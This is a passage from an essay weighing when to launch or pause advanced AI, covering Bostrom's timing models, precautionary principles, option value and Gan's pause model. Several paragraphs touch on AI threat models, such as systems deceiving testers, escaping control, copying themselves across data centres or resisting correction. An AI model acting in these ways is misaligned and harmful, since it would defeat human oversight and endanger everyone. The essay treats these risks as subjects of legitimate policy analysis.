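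Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. Fast progress soon makes the risk low, and slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. In the slow case, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is after about nine years, when there is still a 32% chance of killing everyone.

The death rate in these examples is also too high for short waits. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths annually, more than three times the 62 million (0.76%) that Bostrom's own daily figure implies. He chose 2.5% because it gives the right average lifespan, but real death rates start low and climb with age, so far fewer people would die during a five-year wait than the model assumes. Using 0.76% in the simplified rule doubles the wait in the first example to about ten years and raises the wait in the second from zero to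 three or four years. Both new waits are slight overestimates, because the people now alive would grow older in the meantime.

The best wait also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old in a rich country has about a 5% or 6% chance of dying each year. Under the simplified rule in the first example, the best wait is less than two years for someone that age and more than 15 years for a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of welfare suggest, has a further reason to favor speed.

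He considers the view that a life is more or less complete at about 70 and later years add little, which would favour the young. He rejects it because extra years are unattractive today mostly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

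### Discounting, better lives and a late pause

So far a year of life has counted the same whenever it comes. Many people care less about distant years than about near ones, and Bostrom models this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. Discounting shrinks the value of centuries of extra life but hardly changes the value of the next few decades, which people would lose if the launch failed. Discounting by itself therefore favours a longer wait.

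A better life after the launch favors launching sooner. If the gain in quality is large enough, discounting also switches from favoring delay to favoring an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike putting off the better life. Bostrom also allows for people who would refuse to gamble their remaining years on a coin toss that might double them. Most people would refuse, which implies that they value the thousandth year of life less than the tenth.

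The table gives results calculated from the formulas in his appendices, for a starting risk of 30% that falls by 20% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No discounting, life equally good | 5.0 years | 10% |
| 3% discount rate | 5.5 years | 9% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 3.3 years | 14% |
| The same, with reluctance to gamble years of life | 4.4 years | 11% |
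| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good | 2.1 years | 19% |

Making the future even better changes little after that. The best wait in this example would never drop below about 1.9 years, however good life became, because people would have to survive the launch to enjoy it. The results are fairly stable in this sense, but they involve launching at a level of risk that most people would find appalling.

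The later models no longer assume that safety progress is steady. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once one exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with safety work, so Bostrom expects a burst of rapid progress lasting weeks or months, followed by a slower period. Under the simplified rule, while safety work is cutting the risk by 70% a year, it is worth waiting until the risk is down to about 2%. When progress slows to 5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is still above about a third.

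Bostrom therefore advises developing the system quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before releasing it widely. In some of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the early research to reach the productive period sooner.

He also models safety tests, assuming that a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails any given test 20% of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even tests this crude help, because a developer can launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, but only if the developer is willing to act on a failure.

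Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, but his conclusion still contradicts Andreessen's. He finds that some deceleration would usually save lives, provided it comes at the right time. His case against stopping now depends heavily on the guess that safety work will go much faster once the dangerous system exists. If that system could deceive its testers or escape from them, the period he expects to be the most productive would also be dangerous, but his models put all of the risk at the launch.

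### Killing most people to save the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says that p can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. So the 97% limit would also apply to a scheme that was certain to kill 97% of people, chosen by lot, and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that scheme monstrous. Yet a 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse, because the scheme would leave about 250 million survivors who could have children and rebuild.

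In reply to critics who made this comparison, Bostrom says that the simple condition shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models include considerations the condition omits. He adds that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to continue, even if the expected outcomes are the same. Some people also object to a lottery because a few people get everything.

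The first reply is fair, but the same comparison applies to the later models, with smaller numbers. Launching at a 32% risk corresponds to killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest. The difference between killing people and letting them die may excuse a government that doesn't intervene, but it is a weaker excuse for the company that would launch the system. It is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's view that blocking a cure is murder, since someone who believes that can hardly be lenient about a launch that kills people.

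Another objection is that Bostrom assumes aligned superintelligence (superintelligence that does what people want) would end ageing almost immediately. But he doubts that weaker systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials and then spread around the world.

The limit in his first result would stay high even if the cure were slow or unlikely. It would fall from 97% to 95% if the treatments arrived 20 years after the launch, and to 77% if there were only a one-in-ten chance that they ever arrived. A gain of 1,400 years is so large that even a small chance of it outweighs nearly everything else. Progress advocates tend to distrust this reasoning when safety advocates multiply a small probability of extinction by an enormous loss, and they should be just as suspicious of it here.

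The size of the gain matters more for timing. If success would add only 20 years of life, the best wait in the first example is about ten years instead of five, and the risk at launch is about 3%.

Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, they could wait 50 years with fewer deaths than occur in ten years at present rates. But he treats this only as a variation on his main model and never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. That is a serious gap in an argument about people with little time left to live, because money and talent could go into research on ageing instead, and existing AI tools might help with it.

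The models also include only two outcomes of a launch, long life and sudden death. A superintelligence might instead leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship, run by the system itself or by whoever controls it. If life under that dictatorship were worse than death, q1 would be negative in that outcome, and the acceptable risk would be lower.

### Whether people would accept the operation

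The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides whether to have her own operation, while the developer of a superintelligence would decide for everyone. This is one of Haggstrom's main complaints in *Full speed ahead!* He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in the paper.

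Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being instead of what they want. Most people, he suspects, would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. They also want their children to have a future and the world to go on. Bostrom briefly argues that the effects of concern for others roughly cancel out, since old people care about their grandchildren but young people care about their grandparents too. That argument covers only relatives and friends who are already alive. It leaves out the hope of having grandchildren one day and the wish that humanity should continue.

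Haggstrom's most personal charge is that Bostrom uses the paper's stated limits to avoid responsibility, since he can tell alarmed readers that he was only working out what one view implies. In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of the truth, and that philosophers can usefully examine one part at a time. He also points out that governments spend very little on people who might live thousands of years from now, so they behave more in line with a view centred on the living than with its opposite.

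That defence seems reasonable for a philosophy paper. But the main finding in the abstract ends with "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and many readers will remember that phrase without the assumptions behind it.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. If our descendants settled other star systems, they could support an immense number of happy lives, so each year of delay means that a huge number of people never live. He still put reducing extinction risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of that time, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

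If the future lasts at least a billion years and its value is spread evenly over that time, 1% of that value equals at least ten million years' worth. For someone who gives future people the same weight as present ones, delaying AI by five or even fifty years for safety research is trivial compared with the benefit of a small reduction in risk.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because they start from different views about who counts. Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would give speed more weight. Haggstrom has been uneasy about both conclusions. In a 2016 book, he worried that politicians might take literally another of Bostrom's claims about the distant future, that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He now has the same worry about the paper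 on timing.

Most people's views probably fall somewhere between these, and a little concern for future people changes Bostrom's new result greatly. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their expected years for later generations. In the first example, the wait would grow from five years to nearly 13, and the risk at launch would fall from about 10% to under 2%. Once the risk has fallen that far, each further year of waiting leaves people alive today worse off on balance, but their loss is small compared with what is at stake for everyone who might come later.

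Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, rejects the argument from astronomical waste as applied to AI. He argues that AI systems that replaced us could settle the galaxy themselves, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to do so. If the AI systems' lives had value, much of the future that Bostrom described in 2003 would still happen. Barnett also thinks that people alive today deserve much more weight than the argument gives them, because nobody can predict how our choices will affect the world millions of years from now. If the distant future is left out of the calculation, the deaths that delay would cause again look like a strong reason against it.

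His first point depends on whether such systems would be conscious and have lives worth living, which nobody knows. The numbers in *Astronomical Waste* are so large that even slight doubt about this is enough to justify a long delay. If there were only a 1% chance that the systems that replaced us would have no experiences at all, reducing the risk of replacement by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of about 100,000 years. Replacement would also kill everyone now alive, which is the loss that matters on the person-affecting view.

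The second point is stronger because it applies to the calculations. Multiplying a guess about the next decade by a billion years gives a result no more reliable than the guess. Still, uncertainty about the distant future is a weak reason to ignore extinction, because extinction is one of the few events whose effect on later human generations is easy to predict.

### Trading lives for growth

Progress advocates value AI for prosperity as well as medicine. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighed that prosperity against the risk of extinction. In his simplest example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year that people use it. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep what it has gained, after which both the growth and the risk end.

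To decide when to stop running AI, Jones needs to know how much people would pay to stay alive. He assumes that a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption, and that each additional year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them compared with staying alive, so at some point they should stop.

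The stopping point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If doubling someone's income adds the same amount of well-being whether they are rich or poor, society should run AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If the benefit shrinks faster, at a rate many economists find just as plausible, society should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption would have grown by 57% and the total risk of extinction would be 4%.

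A modest change in one assumption about preferences therefore turns a one-in-three chance of extinction from acceptable to far too high. Under the more cautious assumption, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of only about 14%, because it could raise well-being by no more than a sixth.

Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces death rates, because the value of extra consumption falls much faster than the value of extra life. Under Bostrom's simple condition, doubling everyone's remaining lifespan would justify a 50% risk even with no gain in wealth. If so, the possible cures matter much more to the case for going fast than economic growth does, and Andreessen was right to argue in terms of lives. But critics of delay then have to defend specific expectations about medicine, which are much less certain than technology's general record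 of making people richer.

### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks a similar question about science as a whole. Clancy is an economist who worked on innovation policy at Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. He first estimates the benefits of science from higher incomes and better health, and finds that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

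He then adds the danger that advances in biology will let small groups engineer new viruses. He calls the period that begins when this becomes possible the "time of perils". In *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he gives a hypothetical example in which better funding speeds up science by 10%, so a cheap genetic engineering tool arrives in year nine instead of year ten. Everyone gets the benefits a year earlier, but terrorists also get the tool sooner. If advanced AI would have provided a defence in year ten, faster biology leaves a year in which the weapon exists without a defence.

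In Clancy's model, faster science is worth it as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of the population a year on average, or about 12 million people at today's population. This assumes that the dangers can't end civilisation.

To estimate how likely such harm is, Clancy uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which about 170 people debated long-term risks for months. Half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and half were experts on the risks.

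| Median forecast that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| By 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| By 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |

The experts' forecasts imply about 20 times as many deaths a year from the new dangers as the superforecasters' forecasts do, but both figures are well below 0.15%. If the worst possible outcome is a terrible pandemic that civilisation survives, the progress advocates are right and science should go faster.

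The experts' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction is about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of Clancy's model, someone who accepts the experts' figure should oppose faster science if they value the future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare. Anyone who expects civilisation to last a few more centuries and values those centuries roughly as much as the present would meet that condition. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure would have to value the future far more highly before opposing faster science. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters but treats the choice between the two groups as unsettled.

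His model uses a discount rate of 2% a year, for a reason similar to Barnett's second argument. He assumes a one-in-fifty chance each year that the world changes so much that we can no longer learn anything from past trends. He still cares about people in the distant future, but he thinks we can't tell whether a policy today would help or hurt them. This makes sense for a grant that slightly improves peer review, but extinction is different, and he counts it separately, through the value of the future it would destroy.

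Economists have also found reasons to think growth might lower the total risk. In the 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner that Clancy describes, richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth could get the world through its most dangerous period sooner, even if each year in that period were riskier. Clancy also asked whether better science could directly reduce the dangers it creates. He assumed that an extra year of scientific progress would reduce those dangers by about as much as it now reduces deaths in general, and found that this barely changed his results.

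Clancy leaves the risk from AI out of his estimates, partly because companies drive AI research while universities still do most of the basic work in biology. His figures therefore can't be used to estimate the losses from pausing frontier AI. They do suggest that the two sides could agree about nearly all the benefits of progress and still disagree about how fast to proceed, because they differ on one forecast that nobody can yet check.

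In the interview he also considers the possibility that it is already too late, because scientists have published everything a terrorist would need and AI will eventually help someone put it together. Slowing science would then sacrifice its benefits without preventing anything, so the best policy would be to go faster and look for defences. He puts the chance that it is already too late at about 50%, while stressing that he isn't a biologist. Someone who thinks the main ideas behind superintelligence are already public could make the same argument against pausing AI. The argument would be weaker for AI, because training a frontier model also takes enormous computing power, which governments can restrict even after the ideas have spread.

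## Irreversible harm, and whether to learn by waiting or by use

Critics of precaution such as Thierer and Wildavsky rely on trial and error, which works only if some people survive an error and can learn from it. That was true of the Comet, the first jet airliner. In 1954 two Comets broke apart in flight, killing 56 people. Britain grounded the fleet, and investigators put a Comet's cabin in a water tank and varied the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. Engineers have designed airliners to withstand that kind of fatigue ever since.

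If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. An AI takeover that spared people would be almost as bad for trial and error, because they might understand exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to fix it. Even someone who accepts that people usually learn best by trying things needs to know when to stop relying on trial and error.

### The arithmetic of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve the principle for risks of ruin. A gambler who loses everything can't play again, however good the later bets would have been. They call ruin an absorbing barrier because whatever reaches it stays there, as a species does when it goes extinct.

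If each gamble carries a probability p of ruin and the gambles are independent, the chance of ruin after n gambles is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a gamble with a 1% chance of ruin is taken 100 times, the chance of ruin at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone who looks at each gamble separately may find a 1% risk reasonable every time, and surviving one gamble makes the next look more acceptable. Winning along the way doesn't help, because the winnings are also lost in ruin.

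Taleb and colleagues use the example of a one in ten thousand risk, which adds up to a 63% chance of ruin after about 10,000 gambles. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. That goes too far, because a society that took one such gamble a year would have an even chance of lasting nearly 7,000 years. The total risk also stays small if the risk of each gamble falls fast enough. If the first gamble carries a 1% risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, the total never goes above 2%.

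Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite gain can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This argument runs into Sunstein's contradiction, because an asteroid might ruin a society that lacks advanced AI. They treat the ordinary risks of nature as practically zero, on the grounds that the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But that is the record of life as a whole, and nearly all the species that ever lived are extinct.

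Taleb and colleagues make a stronger point about evidence. Regulators normally estimate a danger by counting past accidents or running trials. With ruin, the first conclusive evidence is the ruin itself, so the absence of past accidents proves very little. Taleb and colleagues would instead ask whether the harm could spread across the world, which people can often judge from how closely things are connected, without knowing any probabilities. They consider the harm from nuclear power comparatively limited, but want severe restrictions on genetically modified crops, which they think could do damage everywhere. Where harm stays local, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and they don't object to the bottom-up tinkering that progress advocates admire.

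Applied to AI, this test would separate a faulty diagnostic tool in one hospital from a system that could copy itself between data centres. However, most software runs on connected machines, so a regulator who looked only at connections would stop many harmless products. The regulator would also need reason to think a system could do serious damage once it had spread.

### One gamble or many

The 63% figure applies to AI only if developing it is a series of separate gambles. Bostrom's timing model includes only one gamble, the launch of a superintelligence, so the arithmetic of repeated risks does not affect his calculation.

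Several companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. Whether the risks add up depends on where they come from. Suppose experts put the risk at 1% because they aren't sure whether models of this kind could ever escape control. If no such model could, 100 releases are as safe as one, and if they could, the first release is already fatal, so the total risk is 1% however many models are released. But if every training run has its own 1% chance of producing a model with dangerous aims, the total risk over 100 runs is about 63%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Surviving the early releases would be evidence that similar models are safe, but weaker evidence about much more capable ones.

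The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, points out that the precautionary principle gives different answers depending on how many model releases a regulator considers together. One more release of a slightly better model adds very little to the chance of extinction, so it doesn't trigger the principle, and its benefits make it look worthwhile. The whole series of releases might well trigger it. If each release carried a risk of one in a thousand, 50 of them would carry a total risk of about 5%. The principle doesn't specify whether the regulator should judge the single release or the series. Vredenburgh suspects that politicians will consider one release at a time, given their short-term thinking about climate change.

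A limit on risk would avoid this problem if it applied to the total rather than the rate. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may cause at, for example, 1% a month. If three companies all ran at that cap for a year, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%. Gan calculates that a slightly looser cap would allow a total risk of up to 77% over 30 months, although the companies in his simulations are usually well below the cap. He notes that a budget for cumulative risk would limit the total directly.

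Vredenburgh also describes a danger that no single release causes. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a nuclear war, from accumulative ones, in which society gradually becomes more fragile until a shock brings it down. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so the early failures didn't lead to stricter regulation. Something similar might happen as companies, armies and governments hand more of their work to interconnected AI systems.

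This is a problem for trial and error even without extinction, because the trials keep succeeding until the whole system fails. Central banks now run stress tests to work out how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh would like similar tests of how well society could cope with AI failures, but these don't exist yet.

### Gardiner's core principle

Many philosophers have tried to express precaution as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule suits cases where the probabilities are unknown, because it doesn't use them. But it is a terrible general guide to life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields either 7 or 6 and another that yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

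In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule, which he called a core precautionary principle. It tells people to follow maximin only under certain conditions, most of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- People care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
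- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are in some adequate sense realistic.

He gives buying insurance as an everyday example. He also thinks the principle suits climate change, where people disagree about precaution because they disagree about whether the conditions hold.

Extinction from AI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and most people would agree that the probability estimates are insecure. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone with a fatal disease cares a great deal about what advanced AI might add to the guaranteed minimum, which for that person is death. Bostrom's comparison with surgery extends this to everyone now alive. The economist Jonathan Aldred has suggested a reading of the condition that would help the safety side, in which some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. But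 a progress advocate who would accept a small risk of extinction to end ageing has no reason to adopt that reading.

The answer also depends on the proposed precaution. A ban would give up all the gains from more advanced AI for as long as it lasted, whereas a six-month pause would only delay them. It is much easier to believe that people care relatively little about a six-month delay, except for those who would die in those months.

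### Imagined disasters

The usual objection to maximin is that anyone who can imagine a bad enough disaster gets to make the decision. The economist John Harsanyi gave an example in 1975. A New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job is offered a good one in Chicago, but she would have to fly there. Under maximin, she should keep the job she has because the plane might crash. Applied to AI, the rule would prevent a company from selling even a spelling checker if someone could imagine it leading to the end of the world.

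Gardiner answers this by requiring that the outcomes be realistic. The argument over genetically modified crops shows how people can apply that condition. Parrott Lab, a plant science laboratory at the University of Georgia, summarises the disaster that Taleb and colleagues fear as a chain of events. Genes from a modified crop move into other crops and make them so desirable that farmers plant the same crop everywhere. A new disease then destroys it, and humanity starves. The laboratory objects that this ignores how plants behave. Whoever is right, biologists can examine each link, which they couldn't do if Taleb and colleagues had said only that something terrible might happen.

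People can also examine the steps in the AI safety argument, such as the claim that a very capable system would resist correction, though each is harder to check than the biology of rice. Researchers disagree about every step, but some of the people who build the systems find the whole argument plausible, so it has a better claim to being realistic than a story that experts in the field reject.

Gardiner doesn't say exactly how realistic a threat must be, so the threshold problem arises again. There is also some tension between saying that nobody knows the odds and saying that a threat is realistic, though the two are compatible if people can recognize a serious possibility without putting a number on it. They often can. An engineer may see that a cracked bridge could fall without knowing whether the chance this year is 1% or 20%. But that judgment depends on the engineer's understanding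 of bridges, and nobody understands superintelligent AI that well.

Other philosophers doubt that one rule is enough. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about central cases, and suggests that a collection of precautionary practices, like those used in navigation, matches them better. A ship's captain might post a lookout, slow down in fog and stay well away from rocks without comparing the worst outcomes of different voyages. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends softer versions of a worst-case rule, which give the worst case extra weight but still consider other outcomes. A decision-maker might treat a 1% chance of catastrophe as though it were 5%. They would be much more cautious than an ordinary cost-benefit analyst, but could still take the flight to Chicago.

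### Sunstein's rule for catastrophes

Sunstein gave critics their main argument against strong precaution, but he accepts precaution against catastrophes. Even in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), which attacks the strong principle, he grants that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster.

He later turned this concession into two rules in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under the first, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for an option to buy shares. Under the second, which covers catastrophes, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

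*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives his reasons for the second rule. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a true catastrophe. Politicians tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And regulators may face uncertainty, where they can't assign probabilities, rather than a risk they can calculate.

Critics complain that fear of blame makes the FDA too cautious, but politicians may not be cautious enough about extinction, because they would have to burden today's voters to prevent something that may never happen. The same government can make both mistakes, so evidence that regulators delay medicines too long doesn't show that they would also be too strict about catastrophes.

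Sunstein's support is conditional. In *Laws of Fear* he told regulators who want to eliminate a worst case to consider what they would lose by doing so, and how much worse that case is than the worst case under the alternatives. A precaution against extinction easily passes this test if little is lost by taking it. Examples might include a way to detect very large training runs, or a legal power to stop one in an emergency. Each is an option in Sunstein's sense, because it lets a government act later without obliging it to stop anything now. A ban lasting decades would be harder to defend under Sunstein's test, though it might still be justified, because its supporters couldn't rely on the worst case alone and would have to weigh the lost medicine and growth against the danger.

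### What waiting is worth

Sunstein took the idea of an option from economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker who looks only at average outcomes will make irreversible choices too readily. A government that dams a valley can't get the valley back, but one that waits can still build the dam next year, when it may know more. Preserving the valley therefore has an option value, the value of keeping the choice open. Wesseler and Zilberman used the same idea in their study of Golden Rice.

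Suppose, for example, that a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case it still brings 10 in the first period but causes a loss of 60 in the second. Once people start using it, nobody can prevent that loss. If they wait, they get nothing in the first period but may find out before the second whether the technology is safe.

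| Choice | Value if the possible loss is 60 | Value if the possible loss is 600 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use it now | 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6 | 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 600 = −102 |
| Wait and learn | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Wait without learning | 0 | 0 |
| Use it now, if people could stop the harm in time | 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 | 18 |

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 12, so if people learn by waiting, it comes out ahead by 2. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble in the second period with only one period's benefit to gain. That gamble is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60, or −4, so they would never use the technology, and waiting is worth 0. Using it now is then better. If people could stop the harm in time, a failed trial would cause no loss, and using the technology now would be best by a wide margin. Postrel has this last case in mind when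 she calls mistakes correctable.

Whether to wait depends on the size of the possible loss as well as on whether waiting brings knowledge. If waiting brings knowledge, it is better than immediate use whenever the loss is above 50. If waiting brings none, immediate use is better when the loss is up to 90. Above 90, people shouldn't use the technology now in either case, so a critic can't defend immediate use just by showing that waiting would teach nothing.

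The choice also depends on how likely the harm is. If the possible loss is 600, using the technology now is better than waiting and learning only if the chance of harm is below about 1.7%, because above that the expected loss exceeds the 10 that people give up by waiting. A progress advocate who thinks the danger is real but very unlikely could accept everything in the example and still go ahead.

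The minimax regret rule also leads to waiting and learning, but without using the probability of harm. Under this rule, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, measured against the best they could have done. If the technology is safe, someone who waited regrets missing 10. If it is harmful and the loss is 60, someone who used it has −50 instead of 0, a regret of 50. Two of the rule's supporters, Chisholm and Clarke, prefer it to maximin because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. This answers the critics' complaint that precaution ignores those benefits, though the rule is still cautious here.

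Delay can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die during it. The example includes these deaths in the 10 that people give up by waiting, so someone who expects many deaths should raise that figure. But society can still approve the technology later.

### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI and reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they assume that people learn in different ways.

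Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly industries should adopt a technology, such as generative AI, that speeds up growth but might lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. In their model, adoption should start slowly and speed up as time passes without a disaster and people become more confident. Surprisingly, if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption, because there is more to lose.

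This result depends on the damage being irreversible and on people being able to learn about the technology without using it. In the model, people learn as time passes, whether or not many industries have adopted the technology, so waiting is valuable for the same reason as in the worked example.

The economist Joshua Gans questions whether waiting is the best way to learn about AI's harms. In a 2024 Project Syndicate article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he accepted that AI will probably have unintended consequences that are difficult to reverse, but he recommended more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage. His 2025 paper *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* argues formally that if people discover harms only by using AI in the real world, society should generally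 adopt it sooner, because delay postpones the discovery as well as the benefits. The case for adopting sooner is stronger if people can reverse the adoption.

The worked example gives Gans's result when waiting teaches nothing and the loss is 60. It also shows why he likes small experiments. People could use the technology at a tenth of full scale in the first period, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the possible loss, and then use it fully in the second period if it proves safe. This plan is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6, or 7.8, which is better than full use now and almost as good as waiting and learning.

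The calculation assumes that a small trial can do only a small amount of harm. If even the trial could cause the full loss of 60, it would be worth 1 + 8 − 12, or −3, and people would do better to leave the technology alone. Gans's assumption is reasonable for a tutoring program or a tool that screens job applicants. But if a system might copy itself and escape, the possible harm hardly depends on how many customers try it. A trial inside a sealed laboratory would be safer, provided the laboratory contained the system and the system behaved there as it would outside.

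Learning from use also requires an accident bad enough to change people's minds but not bad enough to end humanity, and nobody can arrange that in advance. Vredenburgh raises this problem for a strategy of deploying AI and hoping for an accident that alarms the public into supporting strict rules. She also thinks a regulator who kept safety rules weak to bring about such an accident would be using its victims as a mere means. This second objection doesn't apply to Gans, who wants to find harms early so that fewer people suffer from them.

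Regulators may not know whether they will learn more from waiting or from use. Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) found that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers.

### The hazard ahead and the hazard of standing still

People can also learn about AI through safety research, rather than by using it widely or just waiting. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asked when it is worth pausing AI development to do more of this research. He models the period between the first AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures are judgments from the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that they aren't estimates.

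The model has two sources of danger. One is having a system of a given capability in the world, which gets worse the longer people keep it running. The other is each step to a more capable system. A pause stops the steps, but the existing system continues to be dangerous. Meanwhile, research produces knowledge that makes every later system safer. A short pause therefore lowers the total risk if

m × A > w

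Here m is the rate at which a month of research reduces later danger, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up risk over time. A cumulative hazard of H corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance is a hazard of 1.386.

At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, meaning that a month of research removes about 8% of all later hazard. The left side is then 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and w is only 0.002, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. Near the end, the existing system is very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, so a pause after about month 16 makes catastrophe more likely. Bostrom's timing rule has a similar form, but he compares safety progress with the rate at which people die of ordinary causes. Gan reports the services that customers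 lose during a delay separately and doesn't weigh them against the risk.

In the scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The size of this drop follows from Gan's choice of m, which he set to match the AI Futures Project's judgment about what a year of regulated delay would achieve. But on his figures, a pause at the start would reduce the risk even if m were much lower, with a month of research removing only 0.2% of later hazard. This is because he assumes that the first system is nearly harmless and that most of the danger comes in the last three months. If the first system were already very dangerous, research would have to be much more productive to justify waiting.

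Dividing every hazard in the model by the same number shrinks both sides of the condition equally, so it doesn't change whether a pause makes AI safer. A critic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% instead of 75% should therefore agree with Gan about when a pause makes AI safer. But the year's pause would then lower the risk from 5% to about 2%, and the critic could reasonably say that three percentage points aren't worth a year of lost benefits, though someone who counts future generations would probably disagree.

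Gan also found that slowing down can backfire, which supports the progress advocates. In one scenario, safety research achieves nothing and a government slows development by limiting research on more capable systems to about 8% of companies' computing power, down from 50%. This raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because the world spends longer with dangerous systems.

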